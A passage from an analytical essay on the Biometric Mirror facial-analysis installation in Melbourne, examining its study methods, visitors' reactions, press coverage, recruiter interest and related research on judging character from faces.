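Showing visitors a gender label is harder to justify. The label appeared before the third request for consent, which was meant to give people a chance to withdraw, so the display could misgender a transgender visitor in public before giving them that chance. The team expected comments about the use of only two genders and received none. They suspect that the display's resemblance to surveillance may have kept away the people whom surveillance most often harms. If so, most people who saw the gender label were not hurt by it, and there is no evidence that they learned anything from it.

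### Judging job applicants by their faces today

HireVue, which defended its software to New Atlas, has since dropped facial analysis. Maurer (2021) reports that it did so in March 2020, after finding that the visual data no longer added much to its analysis of applicants' language. HireVue announced the change publicly in January 2021, a year after the privacy group EPIC filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission (EPIC, 2021).

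Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, estimated the personalities of 96,000 MBA graduates from photographs. Their model had learned from people's own questionnaire answers instead of strangers' impressions. In validation, its scores correlated with such answers at only 0.14 to 0.36, accounting for about 2 to 13 per cent of the variation. The scores helped predict estimated pay, but Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers do not want their study taken as support for using the scores in employment decisions.

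An employer no longer needs specialised software to judge candidates by their faces. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji asked four general-purpose models, including GPT-5, which of two people to hire as a university president (*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, 2026). The models favoured computer-generated faces that humans tend to see as competent.

The EU's AI Act classifies personality-based hiring systems as high-risk and requires an explainable evidence trail for their predictions, according to *Perception or Prejudice* (2026). But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the first of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027.

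## How people responded, and what the study can show

### How the team gathered its evidence

Software logged every session at the library display for 50 days, including how far the user got and how many bystanders stood nearby. Three researchers also spent 51 hours beside the screen during the first 21 days. They watched people use it and interviewed 40 of them, 17 women and 23 men, for about six minutes each. They asked interviewees how accurate the analysis seemed and what they thought about the ethics of Biometric Mirror and any other facial analysis they knew about. Wouters and colleagues also counted press articles and followed the hashtag #BiometricMirror.

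The study drew on forty interviews of six minutes each, or four hours of conversation. The researchers reviewed their notes and transcripts together until they agreed on an interpretation, but the paper doesn't give the number of people who expressed each opinion. Readers have to rely on the team's judgement when it reports what "most" or "several" participants thought.

The logs contain 798 sessions, or about 16 a day. People used the display alone in 267 of them, in pairs in 270 and in larger groups in 261. The paper treats every session as a different user, but the New Atlas reporter had two sessions, so the number of different users was probably lower. The paper also reports 400 female and 398 male users, but these counts are based on the model's estimates and include any mistakes it made about people's gender.

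Users completed 653 sessions (82 per cent). Of the other 145, 77 ended at "age" and 13 at "attractiveness". Age was the first estimate to appear, so more than half of the people who left early did so almost as soon as the readout began. Some may have been insulted and others bored or late for a lecture, but the logs recorded only when people left. Anyone who left upset was also unlikely to stop for an interview.

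### Laughter and second thoughts

Most people treated the display as a game, although the team had worried that they would react with disgust or concern to a low rating for attractiveness or a high one for aggressiveness. They laughed at their own and their friends' readouts, and often photographed them to compare. One interviewee called it "definitely fun. Especially for groups of people like friends". Another described "a computer gone rogue, insulting people". Nobody complained through any of the channels listed on the printed sheet, and only one user asked the team to remove their session data.

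Users' laughter is weak evidence that nobody was hurt, because people also laugh to hide embarrassment, and most users had company. They also knew they were taking part in research. Four interviewees called the display a "social experiment", and one felt safe because research ethics applied. The university setting therefore made the installation less realistic than the team intended, and people would find the same readout much less funny if it came from an employer.

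When the researchers asked where else facial analysis was in use, most people could think only of security uses, such as crowd surveillance and police investigations. Most were comfortable with these uses because they contributed to public safety. British surveys have found similar support. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, a UK government report, cites a 2025 survey in which 91 per cent of the public thought facial recognition was beneficial for policing. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that 65 per cent of participants were comfortable with facial recognition, and that people were most comfortable with familiar technologies for verifying identity. The British results are about facial recognition, not facial analysis, as was one Melbourne interviewee's comment about "just being able to find people".

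Interviewees expressed concern about profiling only after the researchers told them, at the end of the interview, that shops and recruiters used similar technology and that it was spreading in Chinese cities. Wouters and colleagues conclude that the public underestimates how widely organisations use facial analysis. They are probably right, but these interviewees got the worrying information from the interviewer, not the display.

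The speculative scenario led people to imagine themselves as victims. One worried that an immigration officer would think them aggressive, and another imagined losing a job offer for the same reason. A third thought having a "suspicious" face would make you worry about buying a pressure cooker. A man who worked in welfare said computers left "no room for subtleties".

Being asked for consent also made people notice where they are recorded without being asked. One said that "you don't really consent to being surveilled" in public, and another wondered what the permanent security cameras in the same space were recording. People suggested labels beside cameras to explain what they capture, and an app for correcting the data. Many of these ideas came from one interviewee, P11. The paper also lists P11 among the visitors from outside the university in its account of how press coverage drew people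 in, so P11 may well have read the team's criticisms before trying the display.

### Whether people believed the readout

In 2018, Niels Wouters told BASF that "people almost blindly believe what the computer told them was true". He told New Atlas that a surprising number of interviewees thought the data must be correct "because it's a computer". But according to the 2019 paper, most participants "seemed not to put faith in" the psychological analysis, though several did believe it.

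The paper describes people who doubted their results. A man rated low for responsibility objected that he had cared for his disabled brother. Others stopped trusting the display when it got their race wrong, and some compared it to horoscopes or phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

The paper is stronger evidence than Wouters's informal remarks to reporters because it draws on recorded interviews that three researchers reviewed together. The remark he repeated to New Atlas closely resembles one from a single interviewee, P03, who said the readout "must be right" because computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions. He may have remembered this striking answer as more typical than it was. He may also have been thinking of visitors to the salon version, which was showing when BASF published its article, but the paper includes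 no interviews from the salon.

Still, the paper doesn't settle how sceptical people were. By asking about accuracy and ethics, the researchers hinted that there was something to doubt, which could have made people sound more sceptical than they were. The paper's conclusion also refers to a "common misunderstanding" about how objective and valid facial analysis is, which would be surprising if most people had recognised its flaws.

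One explanation is that people can reject their own readout and still trust the method. The carer knew the display was wrong about him, but he may still have thought that faces can reveal how responsible someone is. Another interviewee said that judging personality from appearance "makes sense to use if it is reliable". People who reject an estimate because it contradicts what they know about themselves might still accept a flattering one, or one about a stranger.

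Others were undecided. P07 denied being an introvert and then said, "I mean, I am, it depends". Wouters had told the New Atlas reporter why the data were flawed, but after low ratings for responsibility and happiness, the reporter still asked, "Does the AI sense something I don't know?" A short interview right after the session can't show whether such doubts lasted.

### Recruiters, reporters and a Twitter thread

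During the 50 days, 155 online news articles about Biometric Mirror appeared in 20 countries. A media metrics company put their reach at almost 204 million readers, and the team counted 2,588 social media posts. The University of Melbourne later estimated a global impact of 300 million people. It wrote that this had given "massive numbers of individuals" the chance to experience an interactive demonstrator, though nearly all of the 300 million could only have read or heard about it.

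Four companies contacted the team. An overseas supplier of face recognition technology wanted to add Biometric Mirror to its products, and three recruitment companies, two local and one overseas, wanted to discuss collaboration. The team corresponded with one of the local recruiters and learned that it was interested in using the algorithm in its existing recruitment process, which was roughly the scenario the display had presented to visitors as a warning.

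Wouters and colleagues did not pursue any of these proposals, "given the unreliability of our algorithm". They were right, but their reason is too narrow, because even a more reliable forecast of strangers' impressions would be a bad way to choose employees.

The team partly blames the press for the confusion. Most outlets reported the ethical purpose, but some overseas ones wrote only that researchers had developed an algorithm to detect personality from a photograph. The paper doesn't name or count them. FutureFive New Zealand used the headline "The AI that can detect attractiveness and personality from your photo" and repeated the claim in its opening sentence, so readers who stopped there would have thought Biometric Mirror was a working product.

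Other foreign coverage explained the purpose well but got details wrong. The World Economic Forum's *This AI judges you based on the biases we've instilled it with* focused on bias, but it asked readers to imagine losing a job over a low score for trustworthiness, which the library display did not estimate. The Washington Times (2018) wrote of the display, "Its accuracy is negligible. But then again, that's the point." It also quoted Wouters as saying that the technology was "still in its infancy". That phrase was unfortunate because it implies that the technology will improve, and a recruiter could reasonably conclude that the idea was sound and only needed more work.

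Shortly after the launch, Christine Henry responded with a Twitter thread of 25 short fictions. In them, covering your eyes, which was how people withdrew from the display, has become the standard way to refuse consent, and people do it out of habit as they enter shops. In one story, a research group causes outrage by analysing camera footage from outside gay bars and claiming that the way people make the gesture reveals their sexuality. The story reflects a real problem with the display's design, because a camera has to watch you to detect that you don't want to be watched. The team cites the thread as evidence that Biometric Mirror stimulated thought far beyond the library. It also shows that people didn't necessarily have to use the display to respond in an interesting way.

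### Whether a demonstration can advertise what it criticises

At least two companies wanted the software, so a working demonstration can clearly act as an advertisement. The team's answer is to balance provocation with readily available information about the purpose and easy contact with the researchers. They credit their two launch articles, in The Conversation and the university's magazine, Pursuit, with setting the right tone and reducing the risk of misunderstanding. That is plausible, since much of the coverage was critical, but nobody knows what the press would have written without the articles.

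Easy contact helped in one respect, because the recruiter asked and the team could refuse. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reports that popular chatbots also judge trustworthiness and competence from faces, so refusing would achieve less today.

Information supplied separately is easy to miss, so another approach is to let people see the system's unreliability as they use it. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine* lets users change the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter and watch their personality scores change. A recruiter who tried it would see the fault while using the product. Biometric Mirror could reveal the same weakness, but only to people who tried it twice and compared the results. MOD.'s *Can you fix algorithmic bias?*, written for a later showing, stated outright that such readings were "not very" accurate.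 Both methods lose some of the realism the Melbourne team wanted, since a commercial system wouldn't show users its faults.

### Whether the display changed anyone's mind

Wouters and colleagues write that the scenarios made users realise the broader impact of automated decisions. That would be a change in attitudes, but the team did not measure attitudes before the session and had no comparison group, such as people who read the same information in a leaflet or saw the readout without a scenario. The interviews therefore can't separate the effect of the display from that of the researchers' explanations, the press coverage or the opinions people already held.

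People's existing opinions may have greatly affected how they responded to Biometric Mirror. In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues asked 3,745 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, about software that analysed portrait photographs. They randomly assigned each person to one of two imaginary cases, in which either an advertiser used the software to choose product advertisements for social media users or a company used it to help assess job applicants. Participants rated whether each of eight inferences was acceptable, from 1 (strongly agree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly disagree), and explained each rating in writing.

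| Inference | Average rating, advertising | Average rating, hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Assertiveness | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Likability | 5.04 | 5.16 |

People accepted inferences about skin colour, gender, glasses and emotional expression much more readily in advertising than in hiring. They rejected inferences about intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability almost equally in both. To check whether wording affected the answers, the researchers asked if an inference was "fair", "reasonable" or one of four other terms, and gave half the participants a dictionary definition. Neither the choice of term nor the definition had a significant effect.

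About three-quarters of the people who rejected inferences about character said that software cannot judge character from a face. They thought this without having seen a readout of themselves. If Melbourne's visitors already agreed, their scepticism is not evidence that they learned anything from Biometric Mirror. The installation might instead have made a familiar objection feel personal.

Among the minority who accepted character inferences in the hiring case, 54.8 per cent argued that the trait was relevant to the job, but a trait can be relevant without being visible in a face. The recruiter who wrote to the Melbourne team may have reasoned similarly.

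The experiment is also limited, because its participants were online workers considering a hypothetical case, and Engelmann and colleagues deliberately showed them no faces. The researchers asked whether software should make an inference, which is different from asking people whether they believe an inference it has just made about them. Someone could oppose the practice on principle and still be troubled by receiving a low score for responsibility.

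Surveys have also found opposition to such uses at work. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of face recognition in the workplace* found that most US adults oppose employers using face recognition to analyse employees' facial expressions. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (August 2026) reported a YouGov poll in which 64 per cent of Britons rejected using AI to filter job applications, though that question was not specifically about faces.

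The Melbourne team recommended public campaigns to explain how crowd-sourcing and machine learning work. Such campaigns might improve understanding without changing opinions. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues compared 122 people with AI expertise to 122 without it in *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (2022). The groups sometimes gave different reasons, but expertise had no effect on their ratings.

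A recent study shows how the Biometric Mirror team could have tested for a change in attitudes. For *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used an image generator to make many pictures of, for example, "a doctor" or "a felon", and merged each set into one composite portrait. They showed 291 Americans either the portraits or a plain table of the same biases, and measured their attitudes towards AI before and after. Trust in AI's output fell in both groups, by 0.59 standard deviations of the individual changes. The portraits were no more persuasive than the table, but took 32 per cent less time to view.

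This result is a reason not to assume that a vivid demonstration is more persuasive than a plain one. But the portraits showed other people, and seeing your own face beside the word "weird" may have a stronger effect. The study also had no control group that saw neither format, so asking people the same questions twice could have caused some of the fall. For Biometric Mirror, the team could have randomly assigned visitors to either the full session or a printed explanation, then questioned both groups again a month later. A follow-up would also have let people report harm that they had not mentioned, or not yet felt, in the library.

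### Who was missing

Wouters and colleagues expect that responses would have been starker in a city centre or a transport hub than at a university. They also suspect that the people most often subject to profiling stayed away. They describe the interviewees as having "various ethnic origins" but give no breakdown, so readers can't compare the reactions of people whom the model was likely to misjudge with those of people who resembled the mostly white faces it was trained on.

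A larger sample alone would not solve this. Computer Weekly reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed a nationally representative sample about biometric systems, but the researchers still warned that the sample leaned towards majority groups and might miss the concerns of minorities. The Melbourne team would have had to seek out the people such systems most often misjudge and ask them to use a machine that was likely to misjudge them too.
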